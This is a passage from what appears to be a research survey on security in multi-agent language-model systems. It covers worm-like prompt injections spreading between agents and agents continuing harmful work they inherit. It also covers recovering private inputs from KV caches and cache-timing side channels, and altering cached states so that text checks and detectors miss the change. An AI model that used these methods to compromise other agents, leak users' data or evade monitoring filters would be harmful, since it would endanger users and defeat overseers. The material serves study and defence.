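The worm spread further when every victim received an identical copy than when each agent had to write out the instructions itself, because the wording became vaguer and less authoritative with every retelling. In chains of up to five hops, it travelled 4.8 hops on average when agents recommended a malicious package, 4.1 when they shared a link, and 3.0 when they wrote out the instructions.

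Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found the same kind of drift in attacks that rely on open persuasion. They first studied six coding agents working on a shared project, one of which was instructed to spread an ideology and could only send direct messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the infection usually stopped there.

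A second experiment tested longer chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. After an automated search selected versions that spread well, some messages survived ten hops with most of their ideology intact. Others kept spreading, but their meaning changed. One began as a case for American dominance and ended up as a text about the importance of the computer's processor and operating system. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that, if each meeting passes on the message with probability $q$, it spreads exponentially once each infected agent meets more than $1/q$ others. They judge the present risk to be real but limited.

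An agent may also adopt harmful behaviour by taking over another agent's unfinished work. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents a history in which a modified Qwen model had worked towards a harmful action and was about to carry it out. The only new instruction was to continue. Across four model configurations, agents caused harm in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the same harmful request came directly from a user. An agent that rarely starts harmful behaviour can be quite likely to continue it, so ordinary safety tests would underestimate $\beta$. But each test covered a single handoff, so the results don't show whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on.

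Evidence from live agents is more anecdotal. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six OpenClaw agents that had email, a chat server, files and the ability to run commands. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes eleven failures, including cases where unsafe practices passed from one agent to another and where agents shared defamatory claims. The agents also resisted some attacks, including an injection sent to several of them at once. These are individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate an infection rate. People also started most of the agents' actions, so there was little opportunity for anything to spread without human involvement.

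### Unlike agents and uneven networks

The simple model assumes that all agents are equally susceptible and equally likely to meet one another. Neither assumption holds in real populations, and some of the most alarming figures depend on both. Zhang, Wei and colleagues projected their worm's spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that each meets five others per cycle. The infected share settles at 95% to 97% if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and at 37% to 58% if they clean half. If they clean half and each agent meets only one other per cycle, the infection dies out. The researchers never ran the worm on such a population. Real channels also carry other traffic, and people who read them might intervene.

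Differences between agents usually slow an infection. If only a share $s$ of the population is susceptible, the infection rate $\beta$ falls to $s\beta$. If $\beta$ is four times the recovery rate $\gamma$, the infection dies out once fewer than a quarter of the agents are susceptible. But an attacker can prepare for a mixed population. When Gu and colleagues divided their agents equally between two models, the adversarial image still infected nearly all the agents, because the researchers had designed it to work on both models.

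Uneven contact can help or hurt. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a threshold that applies to networks of any shape. If an exposed agent adopts a false claim with probability $q$, and each link carries an expected exposure $\tau$ before the sender is corrected, then the claim can take off when

$$R = q\,\tau\,\rho(A) > 1.$$

Here $A$ is the table of who can send to whom, and $\rho(A)$ is its largest eigenvalue. If every agent has $k$ links, $\rho(A)$ equals $k$. In a network of 1,000 agents that communicate only through a coordinator, agents have about two links on average, but $\rho(A)$ is about 32 because the coordinator can pass the claim to everyone and receive it back. The average number of links therefore badly understates the risk. But if the coordinator reliably rejects the claim, it stops the claim from spreading.

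Crossing the threshold does not guarantee an outbreak. In the researchers' simulations of 32 agents, a network with $R = 1.2$ had an outbreak, defined as at least seven agents repeating the claim, in about 20% of runs. The researchers also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 tasks, each with one agent asserting a false answer. On average, that agent misled a third of its neighbours: 0.67 of two, 1.33 of four and 1.67 of five. In 12 tasks that ran until the claim stopped spreading, it reached 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in both denser ones.

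More links raise the threshold factor only if each link adds exposure, as when an agent posts one message that all its neighbours read. If an agent has time for a fixed number of conversations, more links only divide those conversations among more neighbours. Niu and colleagues prove that in this case $R$ does not depend on how dense the network is, provided that agents are equally susceptible.

An operator would need to measure which agents read each other's output and how often a contact changes behaviour to apply any of these models to a deployment. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a safe way to do this, using a meaningless codeword in place of an attack. Its tests tracked the codeword through star, chain and fully connected networks of five agents, with 20 trials of each. Even good records may not show how a behaviour spread. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents in the OpenAI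 incident may have found their message board independently or through common inputs, instead of learning about it from one another.

### Containment and its costs

Defenders can make each contact between agents less likely to spread an infection, clean infected agents sooner, or cut off contact between some agents. For the persuasive messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Written warnings worked less well against AgentWorm, where the most specific one reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. Once the malicious instructions were in the configuration file, agents gave them as much weight as the warning in the same file.

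Controls outside the model were more dependable, but only if they addressed the right step. The table shows how often AgentWorm completed each step with the same four models.

| Step | No added controls | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes itself into the victim's configuration | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Carries out its harmful commands | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes itself on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

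Restricting the commands an agent may run prevented the immediate harm, but the agent could still infect others. A sandbox that discards file changes at the end of each session kept the worm from establishing itself, but it would also discard changes an owner wants to keep. OpenClaw already includes this control, but it was off in all 36 configuration backups and 14 active deployments that Zhang, Wei and colleagues found on GitHub.

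Making agents more suspicious may make them less cooperative. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, one of which was compromised and tried to spread instructions that could end in an explosion. As a defence, the researchers gave agents "vaccines", which were false memories of having handled such instructions safely. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3% when agents remembered refusing, and to 90.0% when they also remembered warning others. Agents accepted harmless but unusual requests 87.1% of the time without a vaccine, 87.5% with the first and 87.6% with the second. The vaccines therefore did not visibly reduce cooperation on average, and they preserved both safety and helpfulness better than plain instructions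 did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still warn of a possible trade-off, which could be missed by looking only at an average.

A defence can also spread by itself. *Cowpox* (2025) has some agents detect infectious images and release a "cure" image, which other agents then pass around. An agent with the cure in its album does not become infected. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that the cure must spread faster than the infection, and that it steers every agent towards the same image instead of restoring its earlier behaviour, which makes the population safe but less varied. The paper instead proposes diagnosing infected agents and cleaning them individually.

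Removing links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. An agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With an exposure of 0.12 per link and a one-third probability of adopting a false claim, a network in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbours is both accurate and below the threshold. If the adoption probability is two thirds, no network meets both conditions. The example assumes that agents make independent errors, as does the majority rule for approving actions. An operator also has to consider misuse by users. Hagag and colleagues found no network shape that was safest against such misuse in every environment.

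### Can internal states carry an infection?

The attacks described so far travel as text, images or files. An attack that travels through shared internal states would face one less obstacle, because no agent has to repeat the malicious content. In the chains that Baser and colleagues studied, each receiving model adds its own states to the cache it receives and forwards the result, so the original contents are passed on automatically. But each agent in a chain sends its cache to only one other, so it can infect only one other. An epidemic would require agents that each send caches to several others, and a compromise that still works after every transfer.

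The attacks in Baser and colleagues' main experiments aim to change how the model at the end of the handoff behaves, and none of them copies itself to other agents. The experiments therefore show that a cache can carry a compromise, but not that the compromise can keep spreading from agent to agent.

Translation between models may limit how far an attack can be relayed. Baser and colleagues passed harmless requests back and forth between two models for up to six handoffs, translating the cache at each handoff. From the third handoff on, accuracy on GSM8K fell significantly in all 24 chains. After six, it had fallen by 28.0 to 92.4 percentage points, and 16 of the chains solved at most 10% of the problems. A malicious instruction that depends on exact details might degrade in the same way, as AgentWorm's text did, but Baser and colleagues did not test this.

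This loss of accuracy is itself a threat to availability, because whoever routes the caches decides how often they change hands and could disable a system with ordinary requests. The damage is easy to overlook. With one type of mapper between Qwen models, accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 91% to 8.0% after three handoffs, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs only one token per answer, was still 71.2%. The models kept answering, so a monitor that counts refusals would not have detected the drop.

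Two common arrangements avoid this slowdown. First, copies of the same model can exchange caches without a mapper, and an exact copy loses nothing in transfer. Second, agents can load entries from a shared cache pool. If 1,000 agents all load the same altered entry, they are exposed in one step, while an infection that doubles each round would need about ten rounds. The epidemic model describes this case poorly because the agents do not have to infect one another.

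A pool should also be easier to clean, since deleting an altered entry prevents new exposures to it. But the keys and values of later tokens depend on the earlier tokens, so if an agent computes a cache on top of an altered entry and stores it, that cache would inherit the alteration. In a store like vLLM's, this would not spread the alteration to new kinds of requests, but the alteration could remain after the original entry was deleted unless the operator also deleted everything computed from it.

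## What shared internal states reveal about private inputs

An attacker who cannot change what any agent does may still learn a lot by reading what agents send one another. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent reads a patient's full record to find a suitable appointment, then sends a booking agent the text "Tuesday at 10", which reveals only the time. If the scheduling agent sends its KV cache instead, the booking agent receives keys and values for every token of the record, including a diagnosis that the text left out. Recovering the private input from these keys and values is called a reconstruction attack.

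### Why the text is still there

A model computes its hidden states by fixed rules, so the same text always produces the same states. An attacker can recover the text from those states only if different texts produce different states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost always do. If a standard transformer starts from random weights and is trained in the ordinary way for any finite time, the probability that two different prompts give exactly the same hidden state at the last token is zero. The proof relies on a transformer's output varying smoothly with its weights. The weights for which two given prompts produce the same state therefore fill none of the space of possible weights, just as a line covers none of the area of a sheet of paper, and random initialization and training have zero probability of producing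 them. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same state. The guarantee can fail for quantized models, which use rounded numbers.

Each state therefore corresponds to only one text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the only difficulty is finding that text efficiently. An attacker can do this with the model and the states at every position in one layer. The state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the attacker can try candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, then do the same for the second, and so on. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 100 million trials, while the number of possible prompts has about 5,000 digits. Nikolaou and colleagues built a search algorithm on this idea that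 recovers prompts exactly.

They do not offer an efficient method for an attacker who has only the last token's state. An agent that sends only that state probably exposes less in practice than one that sends a state for every token, but the theorem suggests that the last state still contains the information.

### From embeddings to caches

Practical attacks began with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage. Companies store these for search, often assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the original. In its strongest reported setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

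Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained the attack for newer commercial models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions exactly (ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces) and 24.5% of general instructions. The instructions were 60 to 80 characters long and many were probably formulaic, so the rates may not apply to clinical notes.

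An embedding compresses a passage into one vector, while hidden states and caches keep separate numbers for every token. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested the common belief that a model's deeper layers are too abstract to reveal the input. From a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. That attack used the model's weights. A second attack needed only example texts and their hidden states, and scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They tried four defences, including rounding the states and adding noise, and none stopped the second attack without badly damaging the model's output.

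*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) extended this work to KV caches. Its most effective attack resembles the search described above. The attacker runs a local copy of the model on candidate tokens and looks for the one whose keys and values best match the stolen cache. The paper tested the attack on real chatbot conversations, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and scored the overlap between the original and recovered text from 0 to 1. When the attacker had the right weights and had already studied how the model's caches behave, overlap was at least 0.977 in all five models, whether the cache came from the first, middle or last layer. Because one layer was enough, methods such as KITE, which send a single layer to save bandwidth, do not also protect privacy.

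The attack depends heavily on having the target model's weights. When the target was a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public model it was based on, overlap was 0.868 for the first layer, 0.122 for the middle layer and 0.479 for the last. With the weights of a separately trained model, overlap never exceeded 0.052. But in a system like LatentMAS, where all agents run the same model, every agent that receives a cache already has the weights needed to attack it.

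If an attacker can run the model on a stolen cache, a simpler attack is to ask the model to repeat the earlier input. This recovered much of the meaning but fewer of the exact words. It also worked on caches that a server had thinned out to save memory, although it needed every layer of the cache.

Luo and colleagues argue that operators usually store and move caches unencrypted because encrypting so much data would slow the service. Their alternative, KV-Cloak, scrambles each block of the cache with secret matrices and a fresh random ordering. With it in place, their attacks recovered only noise, response times mostly rose by less than 1%, and accuracy was almost unchanged. KV-Cloak protects a cache from someone who steals it from storage or intercepts it on a network, but not from the agent meant to receive it, which must be able to unscramble the cache to use it.

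### Measuring and reducing what the receiver can learn

To limit what a receiving agent can learn, the sender has to remove private information from the cache while keeping what the task needs. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, propose a way to do this, starting from a definition of leakage. Let $s_i$ be the private input of agent $i$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{obs}}$ the shared states that an attacker observes. The attacker's loss measures how badly it predicts $s_i$. Leakage is the amount by which seeing the shared states reduces this loss:

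$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_i)]}_{\text{loss without the states}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_i \mid \mathcal{M}_{\text{obs}})]}_{\text{loss with the states}}.$$

If $s_i$ is a random four-digit PIN, the attacker starts with 10,000 equally likely possibilities and a loss of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. If the cache narrows these to ten, the loss falls to about 2.3. The leakage is the drop in loss, 6.9, or three quarters of the information in the secret. For a perfect attacker, the leakage equals the mutual information between the secret and the shared states, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A weaker attacker has a higher loss, so testing with one underestimates the leakage.

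The definition also covers how much of the system an attacker can see. Local leakage is what one link between two agents reveals, while system-level leakage is what all the links reveal together, which can be much more. In an extreme case, one agent sends a random number, and another adds that number to the PIN and sends the last four digits of the sum. Neither message alone reveals anything about the PIN, but anyone who sees both can recover it by subtraction. Real agents would rarely split a secret so neatly, but one link may reveal a patient's employer and another a rare illness, which together identify the patient. A coordinator or a shared logging service may see every link, so testing each link separately would miss this risk.

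LCGuard passes the keys and values through a small trained network before the sender transmits them. During training, this network plays against a decoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct the private inputs. The decoder learns to lower its reconstruction loss. The sender's network learns to raise that loss while keeping the loss on the agents' actual task low. If $\phi$ stands for the sender's parameters and $\psi$ for the decoder's, the game is

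$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight on privacy. Because of the minus sign, the decoder maximises the expression by making its own loss small. The main formula in the paper has a plus sign, which would reward the sender for making reconstruction easier and the decoder for failing. The paper's description of the training and its step-by-step algorithm both use the directions given here, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

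Asif and colleagues tested LCGuard on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of situations in which an agent could reveal private information. The table shows results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents. An attack counts as successful if another language model judges that the reconstruction means the same as the private input.

| Protection | Task score | Helpfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
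| PrivAct (trains agents to write discreetly) | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.845 |
| ADAPT (adds noise to caches) | 0.420 | 0.285 | 0.332 |
| LCGuard, trained on each agent separately | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.259 |
| LCGuard, trained on the whole system | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.216 |

With whole-system training, attack success fell from 0.871 to 0.216, while the task score fell only from 0.720 to 0.710, although helpfulness fell more. PrivAct barely reduced attack success because it changes what agents write, not their caches. LCGuard also kept most of the speed advantage of sharing caches. In a separate test, it was 3.6 times as fast as exchanging text, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches.

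Asif and colleagues attribute the difference between the two LCGuard versions to system-level leakage, but by default they also gave privacy more weight in whole-system training ($\beta$ = 0.5) than in separate training ($\beta$ = 0.25). When they tested the whole-system version at 0.25 with three decoders, attack success was between 0.285 and 0.365, higher than the 0.259 reported for separate training. The decoders may have differed between these tests, so the results do not show that separate training is better, but they leave the benefit of whole-system training uncertain.

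LCGuard's main limit is that it offers protection against the decoders its developers tried but no guarantee against others. Across those three decoders, attack success rose from 0.285 with the weakest to 0.365 with the strongest, a transformer of only four layers. A larger decoder, or one trained for longer, might recover more. The developers also did not try the token-matching attack that worked so well for Luo and colleagues. An attacker who obtained the sender's small network might be able to run that attack through it.

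LCGuard may also leave some layers unprotected. Asif and colleagues describe applying the network to the final layer's keys and values, while LatentMAS copies the cache from every layer. If the other layers were sent unchanged, an attacker could use those instead. Even if the reported attack success rate of 0.216 is accurate, about one private input in five is still recoverable. At that rate, an attacker could recover more than 200 inputs from 1,000 agents with one private input each, although the tests used at most five agents and models of up to 14 billion parameters.

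### Caches translated for another model

A mapper removes the protection that agents might otherwise get from running different models. The matching attack fails with the wrong weights, but a mapper converts the cache into a form that the target model can use. Baser and colleagues tested an attacker who sees a mapped cache, in transit or in storage, and knows only which public model it is meant for.

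In a transformer's first layer, the key and value for a token depend only on the token itself, apart from the rotation that marks its position. An attacker can therefore compute the first-layer keys and values for the whole vocabulary in advance and look up the nearest match for each position. Baser and colleagues tried this on 500 invented records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes. Each record had ten private fields, and a field counted as recovered only if the attacker got it exactly right.

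With the default mapper between Qwen models, the attack recovered 94.6% of the tokens, including all ten fields in all 500 records. Across all the Qwen and Ministral mappers, it recovered between 94.5% and 100% of tokens. The Llama mappers reproduce the first layer less accurately, and with them the attack recovered 79.4% to 94.1% of tokens. It still usually recovered names and diagnoses, but it missed most strings of digits, because one wrong token makes an account number incorrect. A more accurate Llama mapper would probably leak more.

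Sending only the deeper layers of a cache would probably still expose much of the input, even though each token's keys and values there also reflect its context. Baser and colleagues trained simple decoders on public text and recovered 51% to 86% of tokens from deeper layers of mapped Qwen caches. Dong and colleagues found similar results for hidden states, as did Luo and colleagues for ordinary caches. The deeper layers add context to the tokens without erasing them, and the target model needs the text's content to answer questions about it. Using deeper layers alone would also require a different kind of handoff, since today's mappers supply every layer.

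These records were synthetic, and the models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. But the first-layer weakness follows from how transformers work, so larger models of the same design should have it too. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a different type of language model, also warns that a latent channel does not protect privacy just because people cannot read it.

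### What response times reveal

Some attackers can learn about private text without obtaining a cache. If a service reuses caches between customers, it returns the first token sooner when a request repeats another customer's text. As *CachePrune* (2026) explains, an attacker with an ordinary account can send a guess and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. This risk exists even if agents exchange only text, because the service caches what they read.

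How much an attacker can learn depends on how the service matches text. In the simplest systems, a request can reuse a cache only where it matches an earlier request from the first token onwards. vLLM also stores caches in blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and Luo and colleagues argue that this makes guessing infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who knows nothing about the text faces $10^{80}$ possible contents for each block. Knowing part of the text reduces that number. If agents fill in a standard form and the only unknown in a block is one of 1,000 diagnoses, 1,000 guesses are enough. Agents often work from fixed instructions and templates, so their text is more likely to be this predictable than free-form conversation.

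A private instruction at the start of each prompt blocks the simplest attack, because the attacker would have to guess that instruction too. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a 300-token document. A full match saved 17.68 milliseconds, but when the beginning differed, the saving was only 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from normal variation.

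Newer systems bring the problem back because they reuse the cache of a retrieved document wherever it appears in a prompt. This suits agents that consult the same documents for different users. But the server still has to recompute tokens that do not fill a whole block, and an attacker can use the extra time to infer the length of the hidden text before the document. Sun and colleagues then used a language model to guess likely words and checked the guesses by timing the responses. On vLLM with the caching software LMCache, they recovered up to 100% of the hidden text when the range of possible answers was small, using as few as 63 requests per token. Their defence pads the text to standard lengths and makes the recomputation take the same time whether or not a guess is right. They report that this removed the timing signal with a negligible loss of throughput.

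Operators can also give each user a separate cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reported that this increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% with Llama 2 70B. The increase depends on whether the reusable cache comes from a user's own requests or from other users. In a dataset of multi-turn chats, 31.47% of the cache was reusable within a user's own requests and 9.45% between users. In a dataset of prompts for many separate tasks, the figures were 0% and 63.10%, so separate caches would eliminate all reuse.

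Long agent sessions resemble the multi-turn chats, so isolating customers from one another may lose relatively little of the benefit of caching. Isolating every agent would lose more if a company runs a thousand agents with the same long instructions. The company could let its own agents share a cache, but an attacker who compromised one could then use timing to probe what the others have read. The study on selective sharing proposes SafeKV, which classifies cache entries by sensitivity and restricts sharing accordingly.

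### Text messages leak too

A fair comparison for these results is what agents actually write to one another, rather than an ideal text system in which they pass on only what is necessary. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined this using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a set of private fields and a list of those the task required. Five models ran each scenario, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs. The paper counted a leak whenever a private field the task did not require appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final output, whether or not an attacker read it.

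Messages between the two agents leaked private information in 68.8% of runs. The final output leaked it in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent, so splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output but exposed more information inside the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues trace this to agents forwarding the whole context of a task when they delegate part of it. An attacker made little difference to how often messages leaked, with a rate of 69.3% without one and 66.3% with the strongest attacker.

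In 41.7% of all runs, a message or the shared memory leaked private data but the final output did not. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, checking only final outputs would miss about 60% of the leaking runs. In one set of tests without an attacker, an output filter reduced leaks in the final answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks inside the system stayed at 31%.

Messages leaked in 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large but in 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may leak less. The experiment had only two agents, so it does not show how leakage grows in a larger population.

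Asif and colleagues also used AgentLeak scenarios, and their attacker succeeded in 88.0% of cases against the unprotected caches of three Qwen3-4B agents. This figure is not directly comparable with the 68.8% for text, because it measures whether a trained decoder can reconstruct a private input, while the text figure measures whether an agent wrote an unnecessary private field into a message. The models also differ. The two results therefore do not show how much more a system would leak if it switched from text to caches.

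Text and shared internal states differ more clearly in what an operator can do about a leak. With text, the sender can leave things out, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large suggests that some models do this much better than others. An operator can also search messages for names and account numbers before delivering them, but this can miss secrets that a reader could infer from harmless-looking text. *MNC* (2026) gives the example of agents that arrange a meeting without saying why their users are unavailable. Even with words such as "medical" removed, the pattern of unavailable times may reveal the reason.

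An unprotected cache contains whatever the sender has read, even if the sender leaves private details out of its messages. Without a method such as LCGuard, the operator has to keep private information out of the sender's context. In the clinic, the operator would give the scheduling agent the patient's available times and the length of the appointment, but not the diagnosis.

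## Altered internal states that text checks cannot see

In the clinic, the scheduling agent might send the booking agent its KV cache together with the text "Tuesday at 10". Suppose an attacker changes numbers in the cache so that the booking agent cancels the appointment. The text still reads "Tuesday at 10", so a person or filter checking it finds nothing wrong, but the booking agent acts on the cache. Agents that exchange only text don't have this particular weakness, because others can check everything the receiver gets.

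The damage an attacker can do depends on their access, and Brito and Baquero distinguish three levels. At the first, the attacker controls a compromised agent's text. At the second, the attacker can also overwrite the agent's internal state. At the third, the attacker knows the receiver's weights and can calculate the most damaging change. An attacker could reach the second level by taking over the server that runs the agent or the software that moves caches. The third is realistic for open models, and a compromised agent in a team like LatentMAS already has the weights.

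### Steering a team through its handoffs

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a LatentMAS team of four agents, all running Qwen3-4B. The attacker could read saved internal states and change either a state inside one agent or a cache being passed to the next. It could not touch the prompts, messages, weights or final agent.

The researchers first ran each question twice, once normally and once with adversarial text, and kept the questions that the team got right the first time and wrong the second. For each one, they subtracted the clean state from the attacked state at the same point in the model. From these differences they estimated a single direction $d$ that captured the attack's effect. They then ran the team on clean text and added the direction to a state $z$ with strength $\alpha$:

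$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha d.$$

The team of agents therefore read no malicious text during the final run. Without an attack, it solved 87.0% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. The table shows its accuracy when the researchers altered one handoff, for each of three ways of estimating the direction.

| Method | Planner to critic | Critic to refiner | Refiner to final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean (average difference) | 0.611 | 0.885 | 0.372 |
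| PCA (main axis of the differences) | 0.434 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| RePS (direction trained to favour wrong answers) | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.195 |

Using RePS to alter hidden states inside the agents also reduced accuracy, to between 0.195 and 0.292. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, altering handoffs with RePS reduced accuracy from 0.910 to at most 0.074. This is worse than random guessing, which is consistent with RePS being trained to favour wrong answers.

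These figures are the attacker's best results after a search. Wang and colleagues tried different layers at one strength, then eight strengths at the chosen layer, and reported the most damaging setting that still produced valid output. For PCA changes to both keys and values, the most damaging setting gave an accuracy of 0.434, but the median across settings was 0.810. An attacker who couldn't test settings in advance would probably do much less damage. Once a good setting was found, the PCA handoff attacks kept 92% of their effect on problems that the researchers had not used to build them.

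Any large disturbance might make a model fail, so the researchers also added random directions at the same place and strength as the PCA attack. Accuracy at the three handoffs was 0.879, 0.904 and 0.723 with random directions, compared with 0.434, 0.487 and 0.496 with PCA. The random result at the third handoff varied widely between directions. Adding directions taken from ordinary differences between clean runs left accuracy at 0.885 or above. The PCA attack therefore did more than add noise. These controls do not cover RePS, so it is unclear how much of its larger effect is specific to the attack.

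Altering keys lowered accuracy more than altering values did. Accuracy averaged 0.655 when the researchers changed only keys, 0.879 when they changed only values, and 0.472 when they changed both. Keys determine which parts of the context the receiver draws on, so changing them can make it overlook the right information.

The resulting mistakes can look like ordinary reasoning errors. In one problem about a calorie limit, the clean team allowed fractional servings and answered 48 grams. After the attack, it assumed only whole servings were possible and answered 0 grams.

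An attacker can also replace a stretch of cached history. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) asked Qwen3 models to explain espresso and, partway through the answer, overwrote part of the cache with cached data from an explanation of how stars evolve. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, sometimes only after hundreds of tokens. All 64 runs involved replacing every layer, and replacing a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The listed settings imply that 108 runs replaced every layer, so the success rate among those would be about 59%. All the runs used the same two topics, so the rate may not apply to others.

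Baser and colleagues point out that earlier studies of caches passed between agents assume all the agents share one base model. Wang and colleagues also measured only wrong answers, not jailbreaks, which the next section covers.

### A plausible message with a harmful state

Brito and Baquero tested all three levels of access on the HiddenBench team described earlier, in which each specialist sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. The attacker controlled one specialist per question. The overwriting attacks changed only the cache entries for the specialist's latent steps, leaving the cached evidence intact. Without an attack, the team answered 21 of 65 questions exactly right in these runs, a score of 0.323. The last column of the table shows how often a filter based on the size of the keys rejected the compromised specialist.

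| Attack | Access needed | Exact match | Rejected by size filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.323 | |
| Specialist argues for a false answer | Text | 0.231 | Not tested |
| State replaced with random numbers | Overwrite state | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| State multiplied by eight | Overwrite state | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| Random change, normal size | Overwrite state | 0.354 | 0 of 65 |
| State from another question, normal size | Overwrite state | 0.338 | 0 of 65 |
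| Change calculated from receiver's weights, normal size | Weights | 0.077 | 0 of 65 |

The crudest attacks left the team without a single correct answer even though the other specialists still sent unaltered caches, so one bad state can evidently overwhelm several good ones. Their damage came from the size of the change, since random changes of normal size did no measurable harm. But an attacker with the receiver's weights could find a harmful change of normal size, which reduced the score from 0.323 to 0.077. In a test with 100 HotPotQA questions, the same kind of attack lowered the score from 0.470 to 0.160, and the filter again rejected nothing.

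This attack needs a separate calculation for each question. When Brito and Baquero reused a change calculated for a neighbouring question, the score was 0.246, close enough to 0.323 that the difference could be chance. Using a single change for all questions gave a score of 0.354. Among the attacks tested, an attacker who can overwrite states but cannot run these calculations can therefore cause only obvious damage or very little damage.

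When the attacker controlled only the specialist's text, the fall to 0.231 could be due to chance (p = 0.146), but the team chose the attacker's preferred wrong answer on 27 of the 65 questions.

### Why filters miss the harmful changes

The team also had a verifier that read the specialists' written statements and could exclude any specialist it distrusted. When one specialist argued for a false answer, the verifier rejected 51% of dishonest statements (33 of 65) and 47% of honest ones (89 of 188). This was barely better than chance, and using the verifier lowered the score further, from 0.231 to 0.200. The verifier had even less evidence to use against corrupted caches, because the statements were still plausible.

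The size filter checks the states themselves, comparing the size of each specialist's keys with the median of the others. It rejects at most one specialist whose keys are more than 1.25 times that median. It caught every random replacement and every eightfold scaling without rejecting an honest specialist, and the team's score recovered to 0.338 and 0.385. It also caught all of these crude attacks on 7,405 HotPotQA questions. However, the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, and the limit of one rejection assumes one attacker. With two compromised specialists, the filter would have to discard about half of the evidence.

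An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid it by keeping the keys at a normal magnitude. A key in Qwen3-4B consists of 128 numbers, and fixing its magnitude still leaves 127 dimensions in which to change it. The filter can't distinguish keys that differ only in direction, but the receiver responds to them very differently.

Brito and Baquero then tried to detect the harmful directions. The best simple statistic caught 35% of the malicious states while rejecting 5% of honest ones. A trained detector helped slightly against an attacker who did not try to evade it, raising the team's score from 0.123 to 0.169. When the attacker also optimised the change to evade the detector, the detector rejected none of the 65 malicious states. The team's score was then 0.092, below the 0.108 it got by discarding specialists at random.

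A stricter detector would also reject honest agents, because agents that have read different evidence should have different states. If three specialists read routine records and a fourth reads the one document that decides the question, the fourth may well look like the outlier. Methods from distributed training that discard unusual contributions work best when honest participants should broadly agree, but developers often build a team of specialists because its members know different things.

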